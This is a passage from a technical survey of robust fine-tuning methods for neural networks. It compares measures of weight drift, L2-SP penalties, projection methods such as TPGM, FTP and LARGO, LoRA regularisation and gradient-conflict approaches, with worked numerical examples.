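This is because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. If the layer is written as one matrix, a 3×3 filter applied at 100 positions appears 100 times, which multiplies the Euclidean norm by 10. Each row still contains the nine weights once, so the MARS norm is unchanged. This objection applies more to the Euclidean bound than to L2-SP, which is computed from the stored weights and so counts each filter weight once.

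### Four measures compared

For one layer, write Δ for the matrix of changes W − W0, and v for the same changes as a single list of numbers. The main candidates are:

- Euclidean distance, √(Σᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²). All weights count equally.
- MARS distance, maxᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|. Only the row with the largest total change counts.
- Fisher-weighted distance, √(Σⱼ Fⱼvⱼ²). Fⱼ is large if the pre-trained model's predictions on its original data are sensitive to weight j.
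- Hessian-based distance, √(max vᵀH⁺v). H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuned model's loss on one example, H⁺ is H with its negative eigenvalues set to zero, and the maximum is over examples.

Even the two unweighted measures can disagree about which of two models has drifted further. Consider these changes to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

- Model A: rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Euclidean distance 0.42, MARS distance 0.3.
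- Model B: rows (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0). Euclidean distance 0.28, MARS distance 0.4.

A limit of 0.35 on Euclidean distance would allow model B and rule out model A, while the same limit on MARS distance would allow A and rule out B. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the MARS distance is the most that any single output can change. For the input (1, 1), B raises its first output by 0.4, while A raises both outputs by 0.3.

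In Gouk and colleagues' experiments, MARS ranked better than Euclidean distance only when used as a hard limit. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on seven datasets and ranked seven methods by ID accuracy. With hard limits, MARS had an average rank of 1.86 and Euclidean distance 2.57. With penalties, MARS had an average rank of 5.57 and L2-SP, the Euclidean penalty, 4.00.

The name MARS-SP refers to two different methods. Gouk and colleagues use it for the penalty, while the FTP paper uses it for a hard limit with one radius shared by all layers. Tian and colleagues report OOD results for MARS-SP on DomainNet that vary widely. With a ResNet-50 pre-trained on images alone, it reached 36.5%, about the same as L2-SP at 36.2%. With CLIP's ResNet-50, it reached 28.2%, against 38.3% for L2-SP and 34.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The methods compared differ in both the norm and the way they limit drift,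 so these results can't settle which norm is better. They show, however, that an advantage on target data doesn't always carry over to OOD data.

#### Fisher weights

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the squared Fisher-weighted distance. To calculate Fⱼ, we run the pre-trained model on inputs from its original task. For each input and class, we take the slope of the class's log-probability with respect to weight j and square it. We then average over inputs and classes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. A weight that has no effect on these predictions has Fⱼ = 0, so changing it adds no penalty.

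Li and colleagues tested Fisher weighting alongside plain L2-SP. On four target datasets, its accuracy was between 0 and 0.4 points lower than that of plain L2-SP. They then restored the original output layer and measured accuracy on the source task. Fine-tuning with ordinary weight decay had lost 14 to 24 points, L2-SP 3.6 to 5.3, and the Fisher-weighted version 3.2 to 4.9. Nearly all of the improvement over weight decay came from moving the centre of the penalty from zero to θ0, and the Fisher weights added about half a point.

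That tests retention on the source task, which is more relevant to robust fine-tuning than target accuracy is, but isn't the same as OOD accuracy on the new task. Computing Fisher weights also requires inputs like those used in pre-training, which someone who downloads a model may not have.

#### Hessian weights

In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) proved a bound whose main term is the sum of the layers' Hessian-based distances multiplied by √(C/n), where n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their bound was 2.26, while they calculated the bound of Gouk and colleagues as 2 × 10⁶⁹. The Hessian-based measure also closely tracked the gap between training and test loss across seven fine-tuning methods.

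The comparison is impressive, but Ju and colleagues took the maximum in the formula over the test examples as well as the training examples, so a user couldn't know the number in advance. Their proof also requires activation functions with smooth first and second derivatives, but ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Their bound, like that of Gouk and colleagues, assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

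Using the Hessian in a penalty would also change which models count as good compromises. In the two-weight example of the previous section, the curvatures were 10 and 0.1. With the penalty (λ/2)(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²), both weights move the same fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the optimum. The Pareto set becomes the straight line from θ0 to the optimum, which was a poor path when we measured drift by Euclidean distance. A Hessian-based distance penalizes movement most in the directions that matter most for reducing the new task's loss. Ju and colleagues use their Hessian-based distance only for measurement, and their training method limits the Euclidean distance each layer can move.

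Fisher weights are based on the old task and Hessian weights on the new one. Neither uses the OOD data, so only experiments can show whether they protect the parameters that matter on that data.

### One distance for each layer

Most methods since Gouk and colleagues measure distance separately in each layer, partly because this allows some layers to change more than others. Gouk and colleagues suggest that a network adapting from photographs to paintings of the same objects might need more freedom in its early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns. FTP, which learns its distance limits, used 174 of them on a ResNet-50.

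Measuring distance separately for each layer replaces the two objectives with one task loss plus one distance per layer, for a total of 175 objectives for that ResNet-50. The stationarity condition then applies to each layer separately, and each layer has its own λᵢ.

Every Pareto optimal solution of the original problem is also optimal in the larger one. Suppose other weights dominated it in the larger problem, with no higher task loss, no larger distance in any layer, and at least one of these lower. Their total distance would be no larger either, so they would also dominate it in the original problem. The converse is false, because a model can be optimal in the larger problem merely by dividing drift between layers in an unusual way.

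The two-weight example shows this if we treat each weight as a layer. With one total distance, the Pareto set was a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With two separate distances, every point in the square between those corners is Pareto optimal, since lowering the task loss from any of them means moving at least one weight further from zero. That includes (0, 1), which has a drift of 1 but lowers the task loss only from 5.05 to 5. The point (0.909, 0.091) has less total drift and a task loss of 0.083, but it doesn't dominate (0, 1) with separate distances because its first weight has moved further from zero.

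So "Pareto optimal" means very little with 175 objectives, and a method's result depends almost entirely on how it divides drift between the layers. A penalty with the same λ in every layer is equivalent to the original problem, because the layers' squared Euclidean distances add up to the squared total distance. A hard limit with the same radius in every layer changes the problem. In the example, limiting each weight's drift to 0.5 leads to (0.5, 0.5), with a task loss of 1.26, while the original front reaches a loss of 0.48 with the same total drift.

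Another problem with a shared MARS radius is that it allows less change per weight in rows with more inputs. A radius of 1 allows an average change of 0.01 per weight in a row with 100 inputs, but only 0.001 in a row with 1,000.

Huang and colleagues state their problem with a single distance, but their algorithm compares gradients in each layer separately. In practice, it therefore explores the larger problem in which each layer has its own λ.

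### New output layers

Fine-tuning on new classes usually requires a new output layer. This layer's initial values are random and contain no information from pre-training, so there is no obvious point to measure its distance from, and methods handle it differently.

Li and colleagues pull the new layer towards zero with penalty strength β and the inherited layers towards θ0 with strength α. In cross-validation, β = 0.01 was best every time, while the best α varied. Gouk and colleagues also tune a separate setting for the new layer. Tian and colleagues did not limit the new layer on DomainNet, and they recommend this for all layers without pre-trained values in the instructions for their code, *Fast Trainable Projection (FTP)*.

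CLIP avoids the problem on ImageNet because its text encoder's output for each class name can serve as a row of the output layer. This gives the layer a meaningful starting value, so Tian and colleagues limited how far it could move from that value, as they did for the other layers. Linear probing could supply a starting value for other models.

For image segmentation, which labels every pixel, the newly added part can be a whole decoder instead of one layer. The measured distance from the pre-trained weights then covers only the inherited part. The arguments about changed outputs also apply only to that part's features, since the pre-trained model had no outputs for the new task.

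### Different weights, same function

Weights can move a long way without changing what a network computes. Consider a ReLU unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight v, whose output is v · ReLU(bx). Changing the weights from b = v = 1 to b = 10 and v = 0.1 moves them a Euclidean distance of 9.04 but leaves the output the same for every x. Starting again from b = v = 1, changing only v to −1 moves the weights a distance of 2 but reverses the sign of every output.

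Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalisation step also has practically no effect, because normalisation divides the layer's outputs by their own spread. The effect of drift in such a layer therefore depends on how large the drift is relative to the weights, and the same absolute drift has a larger effect when the weights are small.

This is consistent with the bounds, which limit how much a small drift can change the function but don't imply that a large drift must change it. But it means that the Pareto front depends on an arbitrary feature of the pre-trained model. Suppose the new task requires an output twice as large. From (b, v) = (1, 1), the nearest solution is 0.59 away. From (10, 0.1), which gives the same function, it is 0.10 away. The same λ would therefore hold the first network back much more than the second.

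Fisher- and Hessian-weighted distances don't depend on how the weights are scaled. If we rescale a weight by a factor of 10, changes in it become 10 times larger but the slopes with respect to it become 10 times smaller, so the two effects cancel.

### Distance under LoRA

In LoRA, a layer's drift is the product BA, multiplied by a constant. The simplest way to limit it is to apply weight decay to A and B, which penalises ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). Tian and colleagues (2024) decay A and B individually in their selective penalty method, and Huang and colleagues measure the distance of LoRA's weights from the origin. This approach saves memory because the optimiser needs no copy of the starting weights, but it does not measure Euclidean drift.

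If A and B are single numbers, a product of 4 could come from 2 × 2, with a penalty of 4, or from 8 × 0.5, with a penalty of 32.1. The penalty for any product is smallest when the factors are equal in size, and it then equals the absolute value of the product instead of its square.

For matrices, the corresponding quantity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which are the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that the nuclear norm of a product of two matrices is at most half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms.

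That 2024 paper is about attention layers, but the inequality holds for any product of two matrices. It becomes an equality when the factors are balanced, so minimising the penalty over all ways of writing the same product gives the nuclear norm. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) credits this result to Srebro and others in 2004. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) applies it to LoRA, where weight decay on the factors is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on BA, whose rank is limited. The factors may be unbalanced during training, and the penalty then controls only an upper bound on the drift, as *GPart* (2026) points out.

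Measuring distance with the nuclear norm favours drift concentrated in a few directions. A drift with singular values 3 and 4 has the same Euclidean norm as one with singular values 5 and 0, but their nuclear norms are 7 and 5. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned with LoRA on a small Shakespeare text. Stronger weight decay lowered the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Euclidean norm. The equivalence doesn't show whether concentrated drift is better or worse for OOD accuracy.

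The origin is also an odd reference point for LoRA. Only B starts at zero, so the random values in A make the penalty on the factors positive before the layer has drifted. Setting A to zero would remove the penalty without changing the network's function, so the start of training isn't Pareto optimal under this measure. But if both factors were zero, neither could move, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. Measuring A from its random start wouldn't fix the mismatch, since changes in A would count as drift even while B is zero and they have no effect on the layer.

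Weight decay is also stronger when applied to both factors than when applied to their product. If an optimiser shrinks both factors by 1%, their product shrinks by 1.99%. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by the square root of the intended multiplier. To shrink the product by 1%, it multiplies each factor by √0.99.

A more direct solution is to penalise ‖BA‖² itself. This takes little compute because ‖BA‖² equals the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), a product of two 4×4 matrices when the rank is 4. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) calls this Frobenius decay and reports that it produces better image classifiers than weight decay on the factors. Those networks had factorised layers throughout and no frozen pre-trained matrix, so the result is only weak evidence about LoRA. But Frobenius decay penalises the same Euclidean distance from the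 pre-trained weights as the original two-objective problem, and the penalty is zero when LoRA training begins.

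## Adding a penalty or setting a hard limit

A penalty pulls the weights towards θ0 at every training step, while a hard limit acts only when their distance from θ0 exceeds some radius, and then moves them back to that radius. L2-SP is the standard penalty method. TPGM, FTP and LARGO enforce hard limits by projection and learn the radii during training.

### L2-SP

L2-SP minimises

L(θ, w) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² + (β/2)‖w‖²,

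where θ stands for the weights inherited from the pre-trained model and w for those of the new output layer. The β term pulls the new layer towards zero. For the inherited weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate α is

θ ← θ − α∇L − αλ(θ − θ0).

The last term removes a fraction αλ of the drift, so the pull grows in proportion to the drift, like that of a spring.

Ordinary weight decay subtracts αλθ instead. If the new task doesn't use a weight, the task gradient for that weight is zero, so L2-SP leaves it at its pre-trained value, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. With αλ = 0.0001, a weight of 2 falls to 1.10 after 6,000 steps, even though the change doesn't reduce the task loss.

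The penalty also has a statistical interpretation. If L is the negative log-likelihood of the training data, minimising the penalised loss gives the most probable weights under a normal prior on the inherited weights, with mean θ0 and variance 1/λ. Weight decay corresponds to the same prior centred on zero, which is hard to justify for a model that already works.

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on a ResNet pre-trained on either ImageNet or Places 365 (scenes). They fine-tuned it on Caltech 256 (general objects, with 30 or 60 training images per class), MIT Indoors 67 (rooms) and Stanford Dogs 120 (breeds). They also tried penalties that can hold single weights, or whole channels of a layer, exactly at their pre-trained values. Every penalty centred on θ0 gave better target accuracy than weight decay, and Li and colleagues recommended the simplest, L2-SP, as the baseline for future work.

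Li and colleagues report that two earlier attempts at the same idea were disappointing. In 2017, Li and Hoiem tried to preserve the pre-trained weights and got no interesting results. The same year, Grachten and Chacón used the L2-SP penalty but started from random weights, and the method behaved much like training from scratch. The starting point would make no difference for a convex loss, so this result suggests that the penalty relies heavily on starting training from θ0 as well as pulling the weights towards it.

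The benefit also depends on the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP beat weight decay on Caltech but did worse on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. On those datasets, the best results mostly came from combining the two, with weight decay in the upper layers so they could specialise. This makes sense if θ0 is a good reference point only for layers whose features still suit the new task.

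### Keeping the pull out of Adam's scaling

Li and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate α. Most later work uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by about αm/√v. Weights with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts.

If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam scales its gradient along with the task gradient. Suppose two weights have both drifted by 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so each has a penalty gradient of 0.001. If the first weight's gradients are typically about 1 and the second's about 0.01, the pull becomes 0.001α on the first and 0.1α on the second, so it is a hundred times weaker on the weight that matters more to the task loss.

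Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, which takes Adam's step on the task loss alone and then shrinks all weights by the same fraction. They proved that for SGD this is identical to a penalty, once λ is adjusted for the learning rate, but that for an optimiser that scales weights differently no choice of λ makes the two match. The same change works for a pull towards θ0. If θ̃ denotes the weights after Adam's step, the decoupled pull is

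θ ← θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ0).

Decoupling also changes the weights that training settles on. With the penalty inside the loss, training can settle only where ∇L + λ(θ − θ0) = 0, the stationarity condition when drift is measured by Euclidean distance. With a decoupled pull, it settles where the scaled task step cancels the pull. If Adam divides the gradient of weight i by a fixed number sᵢ, this happens where ∇Lᵢ = −λsᵢ(θᵢ − θ0ᵢ). The same condition holds for a penalty that multiplies each squared change by sᵢ. Loshchilov and Hutter showed the corresponding result for decay towards zero.

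In the earlier two-weight example, the gradients at the start have sizes 10 and 0.1. If we use these as the scales, a decoupled pull with λ = 1 ends at (0.5, 0.5), the same point as a separate limit of 0.5 on each weight. This point is far from the Euclidean Pareto front. In a real run the scales change at every step, so the result is less exact. Missing this front also doesn't necessarily mean worse OOD accuracy, since Euclidean drift is only a proxy.

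The evidence for decoupling comes from training from scratch. Loshchilov and Hutter reported that Adam with decoupled decay had 15% lower test error (relative) than Adam with an ordinary penalty on small-image benchmarks. Six years later, *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) described why decoupling helps as poorly understood. It proposes that decoupled decay lets the directions of different weight vectors change at similar rates, whereas a penalty inside Adam makes those rates depend on gradient size. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses the refinement AdamC, which lowers the decay strength along with the learning rate in layers followed by normalisation, to keep the size of their weights steady. Both arguments concern decay towards zero, and it is unclear how much of either applies to a pull towards θ0.

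Published values of λ are hard to interpret without knowing whether the penalty was decoupled or passed through Adam's scaling. Tian and colleagues (2024) write L2-SP in the decoupled form and report a sweep of λ for CLIP fine-tuned on the clipart images of DomainNet. The final drift was 0.59 without a penalty and 0.03 with λ = 0.1. But their learning rate was 0.00002, so a decoupled penalty would have removed two millionths of the drift at each step, or less than a fifth over 100,000 steps. The penalty in that sweep probably passed through Adam's scaling.

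Weight decay can also stay on alongside L2-SP. For the ImageNet experiments in the FTP paper, Tian and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.1 for all methods and a λ of 0.00001 for L2-SP. If the L2-SP runs kept that decay and both pulls were decoupled, the pull towards zero was 10,000 times as strong per unit of distance as the pull towards θ0.

### Projection and its link to the penalty step

Projection enforces a hard limit. After an ordinary training step gives weights θ̃ with drift d = ‖θ̃ − θ0‖, projection onto a ball of radius γ gives

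θ_p = θ0 + [γ / max(γ, d)] (θ̃ − θ0).

If d is at most γ, the fraction is 1 and the weights don't change. Otherwise they move straight back towards θ0 until their drift is γ, which puts them at the nearest point of the ball.

Tian and colleagues (2024) noticed that this has the same form as the decoupled pull. Since θ0 = θ̃ − (θ̃ − θ0), the formula becomes

θ_p = θ̃ − [1 − γ / max(γ, d)] (θ̃ − θ0).

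The decoupled pull is θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ0). The two steps give the same weights when

λα = 1 − γ / max(γ, d).

If the pre-trained weights are (1, 2) and a training step has brought the weights to (1.3, 2.4), the drift is 0.5. With γ = 0.4, projection keeps 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 of the change, which gives (1 + 0.8 × 0.3, 2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = (1.24, 2.32). The identity gives λα = 0.2, so the pull moves the weights to (1.3 − 0.2 × 0.3, 2.4 − 0.2 × 0.4), which is also (1.24, 2.32).

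The match holds for only one step. Suppose each later training step adds 0.05 to the drift in the same direction. Projection returns the drift to 0.4 every time. A pull that removes 20% each time takes it from 0.45 to 0.36, then from 0.41 to 0.328, and so on down to 0.2, where the pull cancels the outward step. To reproduce a fixed radius, λ would have to change from step to step and be zero inside the ball, and to reproduce a fixed λ, the radius would have to change with the current drift.

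The pull in this identity also differs slightly from an exact L2-SP step, which uses the drift before the training step. If u is the change that the optimiser makes, so that θ̃ = θ − u, then

θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ0) = θ − λα(θ − θ0) − (1 − λα)u.

So pulling the weights back after the task step also multiplies that step by 1 − λα. With λα = 0.2, the step is a fifth shorter, but at normal learning rates λα is tiny and the effect is negligible. Tian and colleagues accept this approximation to save memory in their own method, which uses the identity to set the strength of a selective penalty.

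With the MARS distance, which sums the absolute changes within each row, scaling down a row that exceeds the limit doesn't give the nearest allowed row. If a row has changed by (0.3, 0.1) and the limit is 0.2, scaling gives (0.15, 0.05), while the nearest allowed change is (0.2, 0). The standard convergence guarantee for projected gradient descent requires the nearest point, so it doesn't apply to row scaling. If plain gradient descent with row scaling settles on the limit, the task gradient in each row points straight back to that row's starting values. This is the same condition as for the Euclidean distance, but with a separate λ for each row.

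### TPGM: learning the radii from validation data

Projection needs a radius for every layer, and there are too many layers to search by hand. ViT-Base has 154 groups of weights if each matrix, bias and embedding counts separately, so even two candidate radii per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, turned the choice into a problem with two levels:

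- Inner level: for given radii, find the weights that minimise the training loss without leaving any layer's ball.
- Outer level: choose the radii for which those weights have the lowest loss on validation data.

Solving this exactly would take a full fine-tuning run for every set of radii, so TPGM alternates between the levels. It takes an ordinary optimiser step on a training batch, then freezes the resulting weights, projects them with the current radii, and measures the loss on a validation batch. A layer outside its ball of radius γ has projected weights θ0 + γu, where u is the unit vector in the direction of its drift, so the derivative of the validation loss with respect to γ is ∇L · u. The radius grows if this derivative is negative, meaning that moving further out would lower the validation loss, and shrinks if it is positive. Finally, TPGM projects the weights with the updated radii.

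The validation data matter because training loss gives no reason to keep a radius small. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so the lowest training loss inside it can't be higher. Radii learned from the training loss alone could therefore keep growing until the limits had no effect. Validation loss can stop this growth. If a weight starts at 0, and training loss is lowest at 1 but validation loss is lowest at 0.6, the learned radius stops at 0.6. TPGM uses the validation data to set only one number per layer, so it has little opportunity to overfit them.

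But the validation data are of the same kind as the training data, so they can reveal overfitting to particular photographs but not that a layer has become worse at recognising sketches. Any OOD benefit depends on smaller drift fixing both problems.

Tian and colleagues support the method with a theorem about linear models that have more weights than training examples. Let ε be the distance from the pre-trained weights to the true ones, D the drift of the fine-tuned weights, and ρ the fraction of the drift that projection keeps. Then

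expected error ≤ (1 − ρ)ετ + (ε + ρD)τ⊥,

where τ and τ⊥ are the average sizes of the parts of an input inside and outside the span of the training inputs. If pre-training was good, ε is small and a small ρ gives the lower bound. If it was poor, a large ρ does. They expect ε to be smaller in the lower layers, which learn general features, and therefore expect smaller radii there. The learned radii followed this pattern in both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base, and they were also much smaller when only 10% of the training data was available.

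The theorem provides weaker support than the pattern suggests. For a given D, the bound is a straight line in ρ, so its minimum is at ρ = 0 or ρ = 1 unless the line is flat, which gives no reason for a layer to keep only part of its drift. The argument for projection depends entirely on the term ρDτ⊥, which allows for drift outside the span of the training inputs. Plain gradient descent on a linear model never moves in those directions, so if it starts from θ0, the drift adds no error there.

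TPGM can update the radii at every training step or only after training. For the CLIP ViT-Base, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned without limits and then spent 200 steps learning the radii. Learning the radii afterward amounts to WiSE-FT with a separate mixing fraction for each layer, and it works only if the models on the straight line between θ0 and the fine-tuned weights are good. The accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 dropped sharply partway along that line, so for ResNets they projected throughout training.

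Frequent projection can cause underfitting, because TPGM evaluates each update by its immediate effect on one validation batch and may undo a change whose benefit would have appeared only many steps later. With a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels by MoCo-v3, TPGM reached 81.7% ID accuracy on DomainNet, against 82.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues then added a term that encourages neighbouring layers in the same block to retain similar fractions of their drift. ID accuracy rose to 82.7%, but OOD accuracy fell from 37.3% to 36.9%. They had also quadrupled the learning rate, so the added term may not explain all of the ID gain.

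### FTP: reusing the gradient

TPGM needs an extra pass through the network each time it updates the radii. Tian and colleagues removed the extra pass in FTP by using the next training batch in place of validation data.

At step t, any optimiser needs the gradient g of the loss on the new batch at the current weights. Those weights are themselves the result of projecting the previous step's weights with the previous radius. By the chain rule, the derivative of the new loss with respect to that radius is the sum over the layer's rows of

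gᵢ · (w̃ᵢ − w0ᵢ) / ‖w̃ᵢ − w0ᵢ‖₁,

where w̃ᵢ is row i before the previous projection, w0ᵢ is its pre-trained value and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. FTP already has g, so this takes only a few multiplications.

For example, suppose a layer has one row, which has drifted by (0.03, 0.01). Dividing by the sum of the two entries gives (0.75, 0.25). If the new gradient is (−2, 1), the derivative is −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, and the radius should grow. If the gradient is instead (2, 1), the derivative is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the radius should shrink. FTP updates the radius with Adam, then takes its ordinary training step and projects the result.

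FTP computes the new radius for the previous step's weights but applies it to the next weights, whereas TPGM would go back and project the previous ones. FTP's approach is reasonable if the radii change slowly, and Adam helps keep the changes slow by averaging over past gradients.

FTP uses new training batches in place of validation data, but their images are new to the model only during the first pass through the training set. Tian and colleagues trained for 50 passes on DomainNet, and for 150 when using a tenth of the data, so most batches contained only images the model had already trained on. Disagreement between batches can still limit a radius after the first pass, but it then reflects noise between batches more than a failure to generalise. The concern about learning radii from training data therefore partly applies to FTP. In the published plot for a ResNet-50, the radii grew during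 training and levelled off towards the end.

FTP's reported average speed-up of 35% is relative to TPGM. On DomainNet with a MoCo-v3 ResNet-50, one step took 0.35 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.51 for FTP and 0.80 for TPGM. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the times were 0.58, 0.68 and 1.07 seconds. FTP needs roughly 35% less time per step than TPGM but, across the published benchmarks, 17% to 46% more than ordinary fine-tuning. TPGM's overhead is much larger in these timings than in the TPGM paper, where it lengthened a training run by about 17%, from 29 to 34 hours.

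FTP has one setting for its strength, the annealing factor κ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1. When the derivative is positive, which would shrink the radius, FTP multiplies the derivative by κ. A smaller κ slows the shrinking, and κ = 0 prevents it.

Even κ = 0 doesn't turn the limits off. Each radius starts at 0.00000001 and grows only while further drift would reduce the loss on successive batches. Adam normally changes it by at most about 0.01 per step. A row with 400 inputs can change by a total of 0.04 in one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.0001, so the limit can hold the weights back from the beginning. If that is too strict for the task, there is no weaker setting of κ. Tian and colleagues needed κ = 0 for the best results on two of their three dense vision tasks, segmenting human body parts and estimating surface orientation. In their 2024 paper, they themselves criticised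 FTP because its learned limits can be too strong and there is no intuitive way to adjust them.

### LARGO: radii for LoRA matrices

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LARGO*, applied learned radii to LoRA. Their method gives each layer two radii, γa and γb, one for each of the two thin matrices A and B. After an ordinary gradient step produces Â and B̂, the layer's weights become

W = W0 + ÂB̂ · γaγb / (‖Â‖₁‖B̂‖₁).

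The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so the layer's drift in this norm is at most γaγb. If the norms of Â and B̂ are 0.5 and 0.4, and the radii are 0.1 and 0.2, LARGO multiplies ÂB̂ by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. The drift can be well below 0.02, because contributions from different columns of Â may cancel.

Training updates the radii as in FTP. The derivative for γa is the gradient with respect to A multiplied by the direction of Â, and the derivative for γb is computed the same way from B. Each layer has its own pair of radii, and only the thin matrices and the radii change during training.

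The formula differs from the stated constraint in two ways. The constraint limits how far the rows of A and B move from their initial values, but the formula uses the full size of both matrices. The formula also has no maximum or minimum in it, so taken literally, it sets the size of the update instead of limiting it, and enlarges any product that is smaller than the radii allow.

LARGO also replaces LoRA's usual initialisation. It builds A and B from the main directions of the pre-trained matrix, found by singular value decomposition, and scales them down. Their product is then close to zero but not zero, so the model starts near θ0 instead of at it.

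The initial radius made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests. With 10% of the DomainNet photographs, average OOD accuracy was 29.8% when the radii started at 10⁻⁴ and 30.1% when they started at 10⁻⁸. With half the data, 10⁻⁶ was best, again by less than half a point. These differences are too small to support the researchers' advice to choose the starting value carefully.

FTP seems to underfit in one of their experiments. On DomainNet with a small vision transformer, it reached 70.0% ID accuracy, compared with 73.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its OOD accuracy was lower too. But the FTP run used ten times the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues don't give its κ, so the limits may not be the cause. On ImageNet, the two methods had almost the same ID accuracy.

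### How penalties and limits differ in practice

A penalty and a Euclidean limit have the same stationarity condition at a solution, and the projection identity gives the matching λ. In the two-weight example, the best point within a radius of 0.914 is (0.909, 0.091). A gradient step from there with α = 0.001 multiplies the drift by 1.001, so projection removes a fraction 1 − 1/1.001, or about 0.000999, of the new drift. Dividing that fraction by α gives λ ≈ 1, which is the penalty strength that produces the same solution as the limit.

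The two methods take different paths to that solution. With the same learning rate, a run with the hard limit follows ordinary fine-tuning exactly for about 244 steps, until it reaches the boundary near (0.914, 0.024). It then slides along the boundary to (0.909, 0.091). After 244 steps, a run with the penalty is only at (0.848, 0.021), because the penalty has been pulling it back since the second step. The limit may therefore have no effect on a run that stops early, but the penalty always will.

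The right λ depends on the scale of the loss. Summing the loss over a batch of 256 instead of averaging it makes the task gradient 256 times as large, so with SGD the same λ has far less effect. The right radius depends on the sizes of the weights and layers, not on the scale of the loss. Neither setting transfers well between tasks. The best λ for L2-SP in the TPGM and FTP papers ranges from 0.00001 on ImageNet to 0.01 on DomainNet with CLIP's ResNet-50. The best MARS radius, when all layers share one, ranges from 4 to 64. Learning the radii avoids having to search for them but adds other settings, such as κ and the learning rate for the radii.

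For full fine-tuning, both approaches need a copy of θ0 in memory throughout training. Training with Adam already requires storing the weights, their gradients and two running averages, so the copy increases that memory by about a quarter if everything is stored at the same precision. The learned radii take up almost no memory. If TPGM projects only once, after training, however, it needs θ0 only at the end. LoRA needs no extra copy.

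A penalty causes underfitting by pulling every layer toward θ0, including layers that have to change. In the clipart sweep by Tian and colleagues, ID accuracy was 79.9% without a penalty, 69.7% with λ = 0.01 and 27.3% with λ = 0.1. OOD accuracy also fell, from 41.3% to 37.2% and then 14.9%, so the strongest penalties kept the model close to θ0 without making it more robust. A hard limit can let some layers move further than others, but it still underfits if a layer needs to move further than its radius allows, and a radius learned one batch at a time may grow too slowly.

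## Using the direction of the gradient

Penalties and hard limits constrain the weights based on how far they have moved from θ0. Gradient methods also use the direction in which the task loss is pushing the weights. They compare the task gradient, g₁ = ∇L(θ), with the displacement, g₂ = θ − θ0, which is the gradient of D.

A step of gradient descent moves the weights along −g₁. When g₁·g₂ is negative, the step moves the weights away from θ0, which lowers the task loss but increases the drift. This is a gradient conflict. For example, a task gradient of (−3, 1) and a displacement of (2, 0) give a g₁·g₂ of −6. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the displacement to (2.3, −0.1), so the drift grows from 2 to 2.30. When g₁·g₂ is positive, the step moves the weights toward θ0 and reduces both the task loss and the drift.

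### Gradient methods for several tasks

The idea comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, each with its own loss. In 2012 Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for a step that lowers every loss. It averages the gradients using non-negative weights that add up to 1, chosen to make the average m as short as possible.

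Because m is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, moving it slightly towards any one gradient gᵢ can't make it shorter. So m·(gᵢ − m) ≥ 0, which means m·gᵢ ≥ ‖m‖². If m is zero, the model's weights are Pareto critical. Otherwise, a small step along −m lowers every loss. In the example, m gives the task gradient a weight of 0.385 and the displacement 0.615, so m = (0.077, 0.385). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.154, so a step along −m lowers the task loss and D at the same rate.

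MGDA cannot fine-tune a model in this form. At θ0 the displacement is zero, so the shortest average, m, puts all its weight on the displacement and is also zero. The model's weights therefore never move. Any method that accepts only steps improving both objectives has this problem, as described earlier.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a different rule, PCGrad. If the cosine of the angle between two task gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient its component along the other:

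gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

It changes only the gradients that conflict, then adds the results. In the example, the task gradient becomes (0, 1), the displacement becomes (0.2, 0.6), and their sum is (0.2, 1.6).

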